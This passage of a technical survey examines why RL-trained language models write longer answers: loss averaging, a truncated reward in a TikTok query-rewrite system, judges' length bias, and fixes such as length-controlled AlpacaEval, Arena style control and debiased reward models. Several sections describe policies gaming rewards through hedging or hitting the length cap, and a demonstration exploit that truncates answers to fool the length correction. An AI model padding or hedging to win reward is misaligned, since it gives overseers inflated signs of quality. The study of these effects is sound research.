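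Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) describe a different drawback of token averaging in *Balanced Aggregation*. If wrong answers average 9,000 tokens and correct ones 3,000, the wrong answers together carry three times as much weight. An ordinary policy gradient has the same problem, so the imbalance is better understood as a source of instability than as a bias toward any length. Huang and colleagues average tokens separately over correct and wrong answers, then weight the two averages by the number of answers in each set. This rule gave the best final accuracy in three of four combinations of model and training data. Token averaging did better than sequence averaging with one model and generally worse with the other.

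The choice is harder for agents, whose attempts at a task vary widely in length. *EviRover* (2026) argues for sequence averaging because a few very long attempts can otherwise dominate an update. *Learning When to Think* (2026) trains a model to choose between brief and long reasoning, and uses token averaging so that the long answers, which handle the hardest problems, do not get weaker updates. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) gives each complete attempt equal weight, which again gives each token of a long attempt less weight. In its example, one attempt has two samples of 50 and 100 tokens, another has three samples of 30 tokens each, and a third has one sample of 40. The third attempt makes up 14% of the loss under token averaging, 17% under sequence averaging and 33% when attempts are weighted equally.

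In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model with different losses but the same data, reward and settings. Its answers got longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO, a variant that limits updates by whole answers instead of single tokens. They explain that GSPO's limit, as usually set, discards more failures than successes, so successes dominate the update and division by length favors short successes.

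Answers also lengthened when the team added a set of harder math problems, even under GSPO. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) attributes growth on hard training sets to GRPO's division by length. But hard problems may also need more reasoning, so the cause can't be identified from difficulty alone.

### A reward that read only 30 tokens

Answers can also grow longer because failing to end cannot affect the reward. *CoRe* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes this happening in a search system at TikTok. When someone searches right after watching a video, a 7-billion-parameter model rewrites the query to take that video into account. The search engine's own relevance model scores how well the rewrite matches different videos, and the reward is roughly the score for videos that users clicked divided by the score for videos that they ignored. The live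 system used at most 30 tokens of a rewrite, so the reward was also computed on at most 30 tokens.

During a pilot, rewrites grew longer from week to week, and the cap cut off a rapidly rising share of them. The reward was still improving. Wen and colleagues identified two mechanisms:

- **Hedging within the cap.** The policy added clauses that named several things the user might have meant. The relevance model mildly favored overlapping words, and clicked videos tended to cover more of these meanings than ignored ones, so the extra clauses raised the numerator more than the denominator.
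- **No cost for reaching the cap.** A rewrite that the cap cut off mid-phrase received the same score as one that ended there naturally.

Length growth from hedging is an ordinary case of a reward that favors length. But truncation doesn't reward text beyond the cap. It only removes the penalty for failing to stop, so some other pressure, which here could be hedging, has to push the policy toward the cap.

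The repair multiplied the reward by one factor for each mechanism:

$$r = r_{\text{base}}\cdot\min\left(\frac{25}{L},\,1\right)^{0.05}\cdot 0.98^{c}$$

Here L is the length in tokens, and c is 1 if the cap cut the rewrite off and 0 otherwise. A rewrite of up to 25 tokens loses no reward, while one cut off at 30 loses about 3%. Even this small penalty can affect training, because the policy learns from pairs of its highest- and lowest-scoring rewrites, and a 3% difference can change which rewrites form a pair.

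To test the repair, the team trained two models on the same week of data and evaluated them on the next.

| | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length in tokens | 27.56 | 22.89 |
| Share cut off by the cap | 82% | 38% |
| Relevance to clicked videos | 0.374 | 0.394 |
| Full reward | 1.334 | 1.352 |

Most of the gain in full reward probably comes from the penalty applying to fewer rewrites. The relevance score excludes the penalty, so its gain must have another cause. That gain is good for users, but it fits poorly with the first mechanism. If hedging had raised relevance to clicked videos, less hedging should have lowered it. Perhaps the added clauses helped early on and later replaced better words. The test applied both factors together, so it cannot show which mechanism contributed more.

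### Reasoning that earns its length

Some length growth under verifiable rewards makes answers more accurate. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained three small models with length penalties of different strengths. Across the resulting policies, accuracy usually rose with average length up to a point, then leveled off or fell. On the 2024 AIME, a high-school math competition, the best length-penalized version of a 4-billion-parameter model solved 24.7% of problems with about 6,600 tokens per answer. The version trained without a penalty solved 19.5% with over 12,000 tokens per answer.

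On the harder 2025 AIME, accuracy was still rising at the longest lengths tested, from 13.3% to 21.5% for the same model and from 27.4% to 35.6% for a smaller one. A correctness check rewards this growth because the longer responses are more often correct, so it isn't drift into padding.

Growth past the peak is harder to classify. As responses got longer, the model's most frequent answer to a problem was correct more often, even where average accuracy had stopped rising, but individual attempts varied more around that answer. The extra reasoning would therefore help a system that takes a majority vote over many attempts, but could hurt one that uses a single attempt.

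### Telling the causes apart

Each cause leaves a different pattern in the training data. The table gives the patterns to expect when only one cause is at work.

| Cause | Within-prompt length slope | Failed and successful answers | After changing only how the loss averages tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model favors length | Positive, even between equally good answers | Both lengthen | Growth mostly remains |
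| Loss averaging | Zero or negative | Failed answers lengthen most | Growth shrinks |
| Truncated reward | Flat beyond the cap | More of both reach the cap | Growth mostly remains |
| Useful reasoning | Positive where longer answers are more often correct | Successful answers lengthen too | Growth mostly remains |

Averages pooled across problems can be misleading here too, because hard problems can produce both long answers and failures. On one math benchmark, Fatemi and colleagues found that a reasoning model's correct answers averaged 3,518 tokens and its wrong ones 11,519.

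In the constant-chance model, a loss without division by length pushes the log odds of stopping by −h Σ A_i T_i for each group. Answers should therefore lengthen only if the better-scoring answers to a prompt tend to be longer. If Σ A_i T_i is negative and answers keep growing, a reward that scores longer answers higher is unlikely to be the direct cause.

A length gap between wrong and correct answers is not enough to show that the loss is at fault either. On the same benchmark, Fatemi and colleagues found that Phi-4, which is not a long-reasoning model, also wrote wrong answers about twice as long as its correct ones. A gap that widens during training is stronger evidence, especially if the widening depends on which loss is used. When Nohara and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter base model with sequence averaging, its wrong answers ended up much longer than its correct ones. Before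 training, the standard deviation of that model's answer lengths for a single prompt was 1.10 times the mean. Training was stable for another model with a ratio of 0.45, as one would expect if the problem comes from dividing by unequal lengths.

Changing only the loss is the most direct test of whether it causes length growth, but the updates must stay comparable in size. Fatemi and colleagues point out that removing the division by length, without dividing by a constant instead, can make the loss thousands of times larger. Several causes can also act in one run. In Liu, Chen and colleagues' experiment, answers still lengthened under Dr. GRPO while the reward was rising, so the two divisions that Dr. GRPO removes accounted for only part of the growth.

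## How much length human raters and model judges want

When a program can check the answer, extra reasoning is useful if it makes the answer correct more often. Most questions people ask a chatbot can't be checked this way, so developers rely on human raters or language model judges, and both usually prefer longer answers. One objection to treating length growth as a failure is that if readers want more detail, a policy that learns to supply it has learned what preference training is meant to teach.

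The objection is partly right. Its strength depends on whether readers value the added content or just the added words, and on whether they still prefer longer responses at the lengths a trained policy reaches.

### Information and padding

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) splits a judge's preference into two parts. *Desirability* covers qualities such as correctness, consistency and civility, which the paper defines as independent of length. *Information mass* is the amount of information in an answer, which tends to grow with length. The paper measures information mass with an entropy formula under which repeating a text adds nothing.

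In one experiment, a version of GPT-4 answered each AlpacaEval prompt normally and then again under special instructions, and the same model judged the new answer against the normal one. Three copies of the normal answer in a row had a win rate below 50%. Answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost clearly, although their information mass was about the same as that of the normal answers. The judge therefore did not reward length alone. The win rate was 16% when the model was asked for concise answers and 66% when it was asked for detailed ones.

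Hu and colleagues also asked GPT-4 for answers in five length ranges. The table compares these with GPT-4's normal answers, which averaged 364 words.

| Mean length in words | Win rate against normal answers | Information mass |
|---|---|---|
| 146 | 21% | 0.506 |
| 355 | 47% | 0.576 |
| 541 | 63% | 0.605 |
| 708 | 71% | 0.622 |
| 913 | 67% | 0.635 |

These results support the objection up to about 700 words. By this judge's standard, a reward model trained on answers of 100 to 500 words would correctly score longer ones higher, but extending the same slope to 900 words would produce wrong scores.

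Information mass kept rising in the longest range while the win rate fell. Hu and colleagues attribute the fall to lower desirability, for instance because of inconsistency. But they define desirability as independent of length, so desirability and information mass are less separate than the definitions imply. The entropy formula also gives similar values to useful and irrelevant detail. Separating desirability from information mass helps describe what the judge rewards, but it does not predict the length at which an answer becomes too long.

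### Human raters and GPT-4 on the same answers

To compare the judge with people, Hu and colleagues recruited 25 professionals and researchers who knew language models well. Five of them judged each pair of answers. A second comparison replaced the opponent, GPT-4's normal answer, with a GPT-4 answer from the same 200-word length range. The table gives win rates.

| Answers | Human raters | GPT-4 judge | Human raters, similar length |
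|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 29.6% |
| GPT-4, detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 56.0% |
| Llama 3 70B, concise | 5.7% | 11.1% | 7.2% |
| Llama 3 70B, detailed | 46.1% | 50.8% | 42.0% |
| Qwen1.5 72B, concise | 9.2% | 13.2% | 8.6% |
| Qwen1.5 72B, detailed | 45.5% | 42.7% | 40.0% |

Human raters favored detailed answers at least as much as the judge did. Moving from concise to detailed answers raised GPT-4's win rate by 51 points with human raters and 50 with the judge. Llama gained 40 points with both, and Qwen gained 36 with human raters and 30 with the judge.

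These instructions changed the content of answers as well as their length, so people and the judge may both have been responding to the added information. When Bharadwaj and colleagues changed the style of answers but kept the content roughly fixed, reward models and people disagreed much more. Agreement about detailed answers is therefore not evidence that people and models agree about padding.

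Against opponents of similar length, GPT-4's detailed answers won 56.0% of human comparisons, down from 61.6% without length matching, so about half of their lead over an even split remained. About half also remained when the prompt asked for relevant and logical answers as well as detailed ones, with the human win rate falling from 66.7% to 58.9%. The matching is loose, since two answers in the same length range can still differ by almost 200 words.

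The team applied the same method to DPO, using the Tülu 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. DPO lengthened their answers by 39% to 45%. With GPT-4 as the judge, it raised their win rates by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 points against GPT-4's normal answers, and by 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points against answers of similar length, so 68% to 84% of the gain remained. But the models started from higher win rates in the second comparison, where a given improvement is worth more points. Measured in log odds, 53% to 67% of the gain remained, which suggests that DPO did improve the models by GPT-4's judgment, but that length made the improvement look considerably larger.

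### Length preferences that vary with the question

A policy can match readers' average preference for length and still write too much for many questions. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, the task is to say whether a tweet is offensive. GPT-4 preferred an answer of more than 500 words, while people preferred a much shorter one.

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, built a reward model that can want different lengths for different questions. One part of the network scores quality, and training pushes the correlation between that score and length toward zero. A second part scores length, and a third reads only the prompt and decides how much the length score should count:

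$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + w(x)\,\ell(x,y)$$

They trained it on WebGPT's comparisons with a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model, ran PPO against it, and used GPT-4o to compare the resulting policies with one trained on an ordinary reward model. Their baselines were ODIN, which learns a separate length score and then discards it, and a reward model trained on length-balanced data.

| Reward model | Held-out accuracy | Correlation of reward and length | Mean length after PPO | Wins and losses against ordinary |
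|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 261 | – |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 125 | 25%, 45% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 206 | 28%, 31% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | −0.02 | 228 | 37%, 28% |

The supervised model's answers averaged 198, so the adaptive reward still made answers 15% longer. Answers can grow like this even when the pooled correlation is near zero, because the reward can rise with length on some prompts and fall on others. Among the policies trained with PPO, the one that wrote the shortest answers lost most often, which suggests that removing the whole length preference went too far by the judge's standard.

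Bu and colleagues also report results separately for "length-sensitive" pairs, where the annotator chose the longer answer, and "length-neutral" pairs, which are all the others. The labels therefore depend on the annotator's choice, not on the kind of question. A rule that always picks the longer answer would be right on every length-sensitive pair and wrong on every length-neutral pair, even if every question called for the same length.

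The test on Reddit questions is better evidence. It lengthened the preferred answer and shortened the rejected one, then did the reverse, and measured how much the reward model's accuracy changed. The correlation between people's ratings and length varied across forums on academia, cooking, baking and legal advice. The adaptive model's reliance on length matched those differences more closely than ODIN's did.

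The gain in accuracy over an ordinary reward model is less certain. The adaptive version was more accurate in two of five combinations of base model and dataset, and slightly less accurate in the other three. It beat both baselines in all five.

### AlpacaEval at equal length

If some of the preference for length is legitimate, evaluators need a way to measure how much of a model's win rate comes from that preference. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) estimates what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's.

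AlpacaEval compares each model m with a fixed baseline b, a version of GPT-4. The judge gives a probability that the model's answer is better. The correction fits a logistic regression to these judgments:

$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\frac{T_m - T_b}{s} + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\Big)$$

The θ terms stand for the models' general strength. In the length term, T_m and T_b are the lengths of the two answers, and s is the standard deviation of their difference. The tanh function levels off, so increasing an already large difference adds little. The last term accounts for γ_x, the difficulty of prompt x for the baseline.

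Dubois and colleagues first estimate each prompt's difficulty from all models together. They then fit the other coefficients separately for each model, so adding a model to the leaderboard doesn't change existing scores. Finally, they set the length term to zero and average the predicted win probabilities over all prompts.

Suppose that on a typical prompt the strength and difficulty terms add to −0.4, φ is 1, and the model's answer is longer by one standard deviation. Since tanh(1) is 0.76, the predicted win rate is σ(0.36), or 59%. At equal length it would be σ(−0.4), or 40%. Under this regression, the model is favored to win only because its answer is longer.

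Correcting for length changed some models' rankings substantially. An earlier GPT-4 version, whose answers were 44% shorter than the baseline's, rose 20 places as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. A preference-trained Mistral system, whose answers were 28% longer than the baseline's, dropped eight places as its win rate fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. Dubois and colleagues consider the pattern consistent with developers of open models having exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers.

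Correcting AlpacaEval's scores for length raised their rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The improvement is not quite conclusive (p = 0.07), but it suggests that AlpacaEval had been giving length more weight than Arena's voters did. It doesn't imply that people are indifferent to length, because the Arena ranking had no length correction at the time.

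### How far length instructions still move the score

A good length correction should give a model about the same score whether the prompt asks it to be brief or thorough. Dubois and colleagues prompted several models both ways. Each cell of the table shows a win rate before and after the correction.

| Instruction | GPT-4 baseline | Mixtral 8x7B | Claude 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 22.9% → 41.9% | 13.7% → 23.0% | 9.2% → 18.2% |
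| None | 50.0% → 50.0% | 18.3% → 23.7% | 15.7% → 25.3% |
| Be detailed | 64.3% → 51.6% | 24.6% → 23.2% | 24.4% → 30.3% |

The correction nearly removed the effect for Mixtral, but Claude 2.1 still gained 5 points from an instruction to give as much detail as possible. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) describes a similar weakness. It varied the length requested from a Llama 3 8B model trained to follow length instructions, and the model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29%. Across Hu and colleagues' five length ranges, GPT-4's length-controlled win rate rose from 44% in the shortest to 54% in the fourth, then dropped to 36% in the longest.

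Hu and colleagues reject the length-controlled score because it differs so much from human preference. For example, it gives GPT-4's concise answers 35%, although people preferred them only 11% of the time. That comparison isn't fair, since the score is meant to predict preference at equal length, and the human results at similar length are a better test. For detailed answers, the score is within 4 points of those results for all three models. For concise answers, it is 6 points too high for GPT-4, 19 points too high for Llama (26% against 7%), and 22 points too high for Qwen (31% against 9%).

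Extrapolation may explain these errors. If nearly all of a model's answers are much shorter than the baseline's, the data contain few comparisons between answers of similar length, and the regression cannot reliably separate the effect of length from that of quality. To show how someone could exploit this, Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. Because the regression attributed the losses to length, the correction raised the score from 3.7% to 25.9%. Penalizing large values of φ reduced it to 12.2%.

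### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Arena's human votes have a similar problem, and its operators adopted a similar correction. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added four features to the Bradley–Terry model behind the ranking: length in tokens and the numbers of markdown headers, lists and bold elements. For models A and B with strengths s_A and s_B,

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(s_A - s_B + \sum_k c_k z_k\Big), \qquad z_k = \mathrm{normalize}\left(\frac{f_{k,A} - f_{k,B}}{f_{k,A} + f_{k,B}}\right)$$

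where f_{k,A} is the amount of feature k in A's answer. Dividing by the sum makes the differences relative. The gap between 20 and 40 tokens counts for much more than the gap between 500 and 520. The regression estimates the strengths and the style coefficients c_k together, and the leaderboard then ranks models by strength alone.

LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* repeated the analysis in April 2025 with features for emoji and tone. (LMArena, which now calls itself Arena, is the company that grew out of the LMSYS project.)

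| Feature | August 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.014 |

If the normalization gives each feature a standard deviation of one, an answer one standard deviation longer wins about 56% of votes between equally strong models. Annotators in the WebGPT data had a similarly mild preference for longer answers, yet PPO still more than doubled answer length there.

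Tone had small effects by comparison, with coefficients from −0.043 for a negative tone to 0.029 for a very positive tone. The coefficient for emoji was close to zero.

The coefficient for a feature depends on which others are in the regression. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, because long answers tend to contain more lists. Small coefficients can still matter for a model with an unusual style. Controlling for length alone moved Claude 3 Opus from 16th place to 14th, while controlling for markdown alone moved it to 8th. Controlling for all four features put it 10th. GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th.

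Arena still uses this approach. Its *FAQ* describes a Bradley–Terry model with added features for style control, and LMArena's *Arena-Rank* provides the code. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the plain Bradley–Terry model became the default for the search leaderboard in August 2025, because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat. In May 2026, Arena added two more features to the text, vision, search and document rankings, to correct for an answer's position on the screen and for the advantage a model has when another model from the same company wrote the earlier replies in the conversation. The changelog lists no newer style coefficients through October 2026.

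### What an equal-length comparison assumes

These corrections treat whatever varies with length as an effect of length. They are accurate only if longer text has no value of its own once the regression accounts for the models' general strength. But longer answers often contain more information, which the regressions do not measure.

Suppose readers care only about information, so that the log odds of winning are c·ΔI, where ΔI is the difference in information between two answers. Suppose also that longer answers usually contain more information, so that ΔI = λΔL + u, where ΔL is the difference in length and u is unrelated to length. A regression on length then estimates a coefficient of cλ, even though readers do not care about length at all. Setting the length difference to zero leaves only c·u, so the corrected score rewards a model for giving more information than usual *for its length*.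 This removes credit for the useful detail that comes with longer answers and credits a terse model with detail it never wrote.

LMSYS acknowledge the problem and give the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and more accurate. They describe their analysis as observational, and they planned to run randomized trials.

Equal-length scores can also overrate padded answers. If two answers contain the same information, a reader in a hurry prefers the shorter one. Someone boiling an egg is better off with the 11-word answer than with the 53-word one, but subtracting the voters' preference for length would at best make their scores equal.

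Evaluators can set a more precise target for length when correctness can be checked. *One Bias After Another* asks only that length make no difference to the reward when correctness is the same, so that a reward model never prefers a wrong answer because the correct one is too long or too short. For open-ended questions, *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* argues that the expected length is often undefined. It therefore states the desired length in the prompt and tests whether the model keeps to it.

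### Judges that share the reward model's taste

An evaluation can't reveal drift toward longer answers if the judge also rewards length. Hu and colleagues used ten popular reward models to score concise, normal and detailed answers from GPT-4. All ten scored the concise answers lowest on average and the detailed ones highest, and the GPT-4 judge and the human raters ranked them in the same order. A policy trained on any of these reward models could therefore earn more reward and win more comparisons by writing longer answers.

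A judge's preference for length can make a policy appear to improve a lot. In the bell-curve example, the optimal policy's answers were two standard deviations longer than the reference policy's. If the judge has the same length slope of 0.5 and the answers are otherwise no better, the optimal policy wins about 71% of comparisons with the reference policy, instead of the 50% it would win if the judge had no length preference. The same effect may have helped the policies that Singhal and colleagues trained on length alone, which did as well as standard PPO in comparisons with the supervised model.

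A prompt can raise a model's win rate with such a judge without any training. The prompt that asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers raised GPT-3.5's average win rate across six sets of questions from 14% to 37%. Some of that gain may be real improvement, but the win rate doesn't measure how much.

Replacing the model judge with people does not solve the problem if developers have already tuned the policy to what people like. In April 2025, Meta entered a different version of Llama 4 Maverick in Chatbot Arena from the one it had released. LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The experimental version fell in the rankings when LMArena controlled for style and tone.

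Such controls cover only the features someone chose to include, so a shared preference for confident wording or technical vocabulary would still raise both the reward and the win rate. An independent check has to measure something other than preference. *Style Outweighs Substance* built a benchmark of more concrete measures of alignment and found that model judges' preferences did not correlate with them. Arena's leaderboard for agents, launched in June 2026, also uses signals from real sessions, such as whether users download the files an agent produces or have to retry a request.

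## Reward models with length taken out

Some researchers try to remove the effect of length from the reward model itself, rather than correct the evaluation for it. A length-controlled reward can be used with any training algorithm, or to pick the best of several samples. By contrast, the R-DPO loss and length penalties in policy training correct for length outside the reward model.

Most of these corrections aim for zero correlation between length and reward. A reward model can meet that target and still push a policy strongly toward longer or shorter answers, because the correlation depends on which answers are used to measure it.

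### A length score that policy training ignores

In *ODIN*, from early 2024, the reward model has two output layers that read the same internal representation of the prompt and answer. One produces a quality score r_Q and the other a length score r_L. The usual ranking loss applies to their sum, so together they must still predict which answer annotators preferred. A second term in the loss pushes length into one of the scores:

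$$|\rho(r_Q, T)| - \rho(r_L, T)$$

Here ρ is the Pearson correlation and T is the number of tokens in the answer. The term is lowest when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score is perfectly correlated with it. A third term pushes the two layers' weights toward being orthogonal. A normalization step stops the quality weights from shrinking to zero, which would trivially satisfy both extra terms. Policy training then uses only r_Q.

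The team trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model this way on 22,065 examples from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. The rank correlation between reward and length (Kendall's τ) fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while held-out accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Eight college students compared policies whose answers were about equally long and preferred the policies trained on the quality score to those trained on an ordinary reward model with a length penalty.

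The correction changed the reward model's choices much less than the correlation suggests. Annotators preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. The ordinary reward model ranked 86.8% of those pairs correctly, but only 39.3% of the pairs in which annotators preferred the shorter answer. The quality score ranked 82.4% and 45.4% correctly. These accuracies imply that the ordinary model chose the longer answer in about 78% of all pairs and the quality score did so in about 73%. A model with the same overall accuracy whose mistakes were unrelated to length would have chosen the longer answer in about 56%.

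This preference can exist even when the correlation is near zero, because the correlation is measured across answers to many prompts, while each test pair contains two answers to the same prompt.

### A curve subtracted from the reward

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct a finished reward model without retraining it. They assume that its score is the true reward plus a bonus that depends only on the answer's length. To estimate the bonus, they fit a smooth curve f to the rewards of many answers of different lengths, and then subtract it:

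$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - f(|y|)$$

The fitting method, LOWESS, draws a short straight line through the answers near each length and gives the closest ones the most weight. It then repeats the fit with less weight on outliers. Correcting 300,000 scores takes 30 seconds on one processor.

Across 33 reward models, the correction raised scores on the first RewardBench by 3.11 points on average, and the most biased models gained the most. Using corrected rewards to choose the preferred answers for DPO improved length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval in all four combinations of language model and reward model.

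The method assumes that, for any two lengths, the longer answers are on average no better than the shorter ones. Hu and colleagues' human ratings suggest otherwise for many open-ended questions, so this correction, like AlpacaEval's, can remove credit for useful detail. The method also fits one curve to all prompts. On RewardBench, the team fitted it to all 5,970 answers, so it could not distinguish a wordy answer from one that had to be long to answer the question.

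In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026) instead use a fitted curve during training. A small network learns to predict the reward model's score from an answer's length alone. The reward model then trains on the usual preference loss plus a penalty on the correlation between its scores and those predictions. Training alternates between the two networks every eight steps, so the curve is updated as the reward model changes.

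The fitted curve rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens and then flattened or fell slightly. A fixed penalty per token corrects poorly for such a curve. If the reward rises by 0.02 per token up to 100 tokens and then stays level, a penalty of 0.01 per token leaves half of the length bonus in place below 100 tokens and creates a preference for shorter answers above that length.

The table shows results for reward models built on Qwen2.5 7B and tested on Anthropic's dialogue data, where annotators preferred the longer answer in 58% of pairs. The last column is estimated from the two accuracy columns before it. A model with 70% accuracy and no length preference would choose the longer answer in about 53% of pairs.

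| Reward model | Accuracy | When the longer answer was preferred | When the shorter answer was preferred | Chooses the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% | 65% |
| Length penalty | 70.5% | 79.8% | 59.0% | 63% |
| ODIN | 70.1% | 78.6% | 59.5% | 63% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% | 57% |

With Gemma 2 9B as the base, the same method narrowed the gap between the two accuracies from 33 points to 3. Policies trained with DPO on data labeled by the Qwen reward models wrote answers averaging 254 tokens with the ordinary model's labels, 244 with those from *ODIN* and 174 with those from Zhao and colleagues' model. Their length-controlled win rates against the starting model were 58.6%, 58.9% and 62.2%, respectively.

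Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the right correlation between length and reward may not be zero, so equal accuracy on both kinds of pair may still be the wrong goal.

### Comparisons that keep length fixed

A fitted curve cannot separate padding from information if the preference data do not. Other researchers have therefore created new comparisons.

In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) first tested how much reward models depend on the prompt by replacing every prompt in a test set with the words "empty prompt". Six reward models still scored the same answer higher in 88% to 92% of pairs, and their accuracy barely changed. Their scores also rose steeply with answer length, with or without the real prompt.

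Their remedy compares the same answer under two prompts. Suppose that an annotator preferred the 53-word answer about boiling an egg to the 11-word one. The method adds two comparisons:

- The 53-word answer should score higher after the plain question than after the same question with a limit of 30 words, which it breaks.
- The 11-word answer should score higher after the question with the 30-word limit, which it meets, than after the plain question.

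The reward model trains on these comparisons along with the original ones. To test it, GPT-4o rewrote each held-out pair twice, making the preferred answer longer in one version and shorter in the other. Ordinary reward models ranked 54% to 61% of these pairs correctly, depending on the base model, and models trained with the method from *ODIN* ranked 56% to 68% correctly. The new method reached 70% to 73%. In one PPO experiment, training with the new reward model led to answers 54% shorter than training with the ordinary one, and GPT-based evaluation rated them better.

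Both kinds of comparison are necessary. When models were trained on only one kind, accuracy on the rewritten pairs fell to 50–59%. Models trained on only the first kind also gave lower scores whenever the prompt contained a length limit, even if the answer met it.

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, rewrite the answers instead of the prompts. They used GPT-4o-mini to produce versions with the same content at a different length, and versions with different content at about the same length. They count a pair as length-biased if the reward model reverses its ranking in more than half of the comparisons where a rewrite makes the two answers equally long. Of 49,861 pairs, 47% were biased. That share is probably higher than in ordinary data, because the team had selected pairs in which the preferred answer was longer.

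The reward model learns from two kinds of new comparison for each biased pair. If it originally ranked the long answer A above the short answer B, but ranks B higher once A is cut to B's length, B becomes the preferred answer in the shortened pair. The model also learns to prefer each original answer to a version of the same length with worse content.

This procedure depends heavily on automatic judgments. In the shortened pairs, the label that B is better comes from the reward model's own choice rather than a person's, on the assumption that the model scores content correctly once the lengths match. A classifier also checked whether each rewrite had preserved or changed the content as intended, but it rejected only at most about 1% of them.

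Kim and colleagues tested the reward models on Chatbot Arena pairs in which people had preferred a clearly shorter answer. The original reward model ranked 25% of these pairs correctly and the retrained one 49%, which is close to chance. On the first RewardBench, retraining raised accuracy from 49% to 51%, also close to chance. But the retrained reward model gave much better results when used to train 3-billion-parameter policies with PPO.

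| Reward model used for PPO | Average length | Length-controlled win rate against Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,048 | 19.0% |
| ODIN, rebuilt on the same base model | 1,026 | 12.2% |
| Retrained on rewritten answers | 1,118 | 37.2% |

Short answers alone cannot explain the higher win rate, since the policy trained with the method from *ODIN* wrote even shorter answers and did worse than the original. Benchmark accuracy does not predict the win rate either. Singhal and colleagues found a similar result with their balanced Stack data, where a less accurate reward model produced a better policy.

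Neither set of new comparisons directly discourages a bonus for length. Suppose that the reward is s(x, y) + b(T), where b depends only on the answer's length. If both sides of a comparison have the same length, the bonus cancels:

$$\big[s(x_1,y_1)+b(T)\big]-\big[s(x_2,y_2)+b(T)\big]=s(x_1,y_1)-s(x_2,y_2)$$

The new comparisons therefore teach the reward model about content or instructions without changing b. The bonus may still shrink if training changes enough of the network. Consistent with this account, Kim and colleagues also retrained the original reward model with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and keeps the network's own weights fixed, and it still ranked only 25% of the Arena pairs correctly. Comparisons between answers with the same content and different lengths, labeled as ties, would penalize b directly, but the team excluded ties from training.

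### Pooled correlation and within-prompt correlation

A correction can remove the pooled correlation and make the reward worse. For example, suppose a reward model scores two answers to a quick question and two to a request for an essay.

| Prompt | Tokens | Reward | Reward minus 0.01 per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick question | 50 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Quick question | 150 | 0.9 | −0.6 |
| Essay | 250 | 3.1 | 0.6 |
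| Essay | 350 | 3.3 | −0.2 |

For either prompt, 100 extra tokens raise the score by only 0.2. But the essay answers score 2.4 higher on average than the answers to the quick question, so the best-fit line through all four points rises by 1.0 per 100 tokens. Subtracting that line lowers the correlation between length and score across all four answers from 0.93 to zero. Within each prompt, the longer answer now scores 0.8 less than the shorter one.

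The original gap of 2.4 between the prompts was harmless because only differences within a prompt matter, but the correction turned it into a penalty on length. With β = 0.25, the original reward multiplies the odds of the longer answer by e^0.8, or about 2.2, while the corrected reward multiplies the odds of the shorter answer by e^3.2, or about 25.

The error can also exaggerate the longer answer's advantage. If the answers to the quick question scored 3.1 and 3.3 and the essays 0.7 and 0.9, the line would fall by 0.92 per 100 tokens. Subtracting it would increase that advantage from 0.2 to 1.12.

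Lamparth and colleagues found both patterns when they re-evaluated Huang and colleagues' fitted curve on five reward models. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 64 answers to each AlpacaEval prompt. The team fitted the curves on 293 prompts and tested them on 512 others. The average size of the pooled correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037, so by that measure the correction worked on prompts not used for fitting. The table gives the within-prompt correlations that *One Bias After Another* reports for each reward model on AlpacaEval and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

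| Reward model | AlpacaEval, before | AlpacaEval, after | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.297 | 0.015 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 0.030 | 0.146 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.022 | 0.112 |
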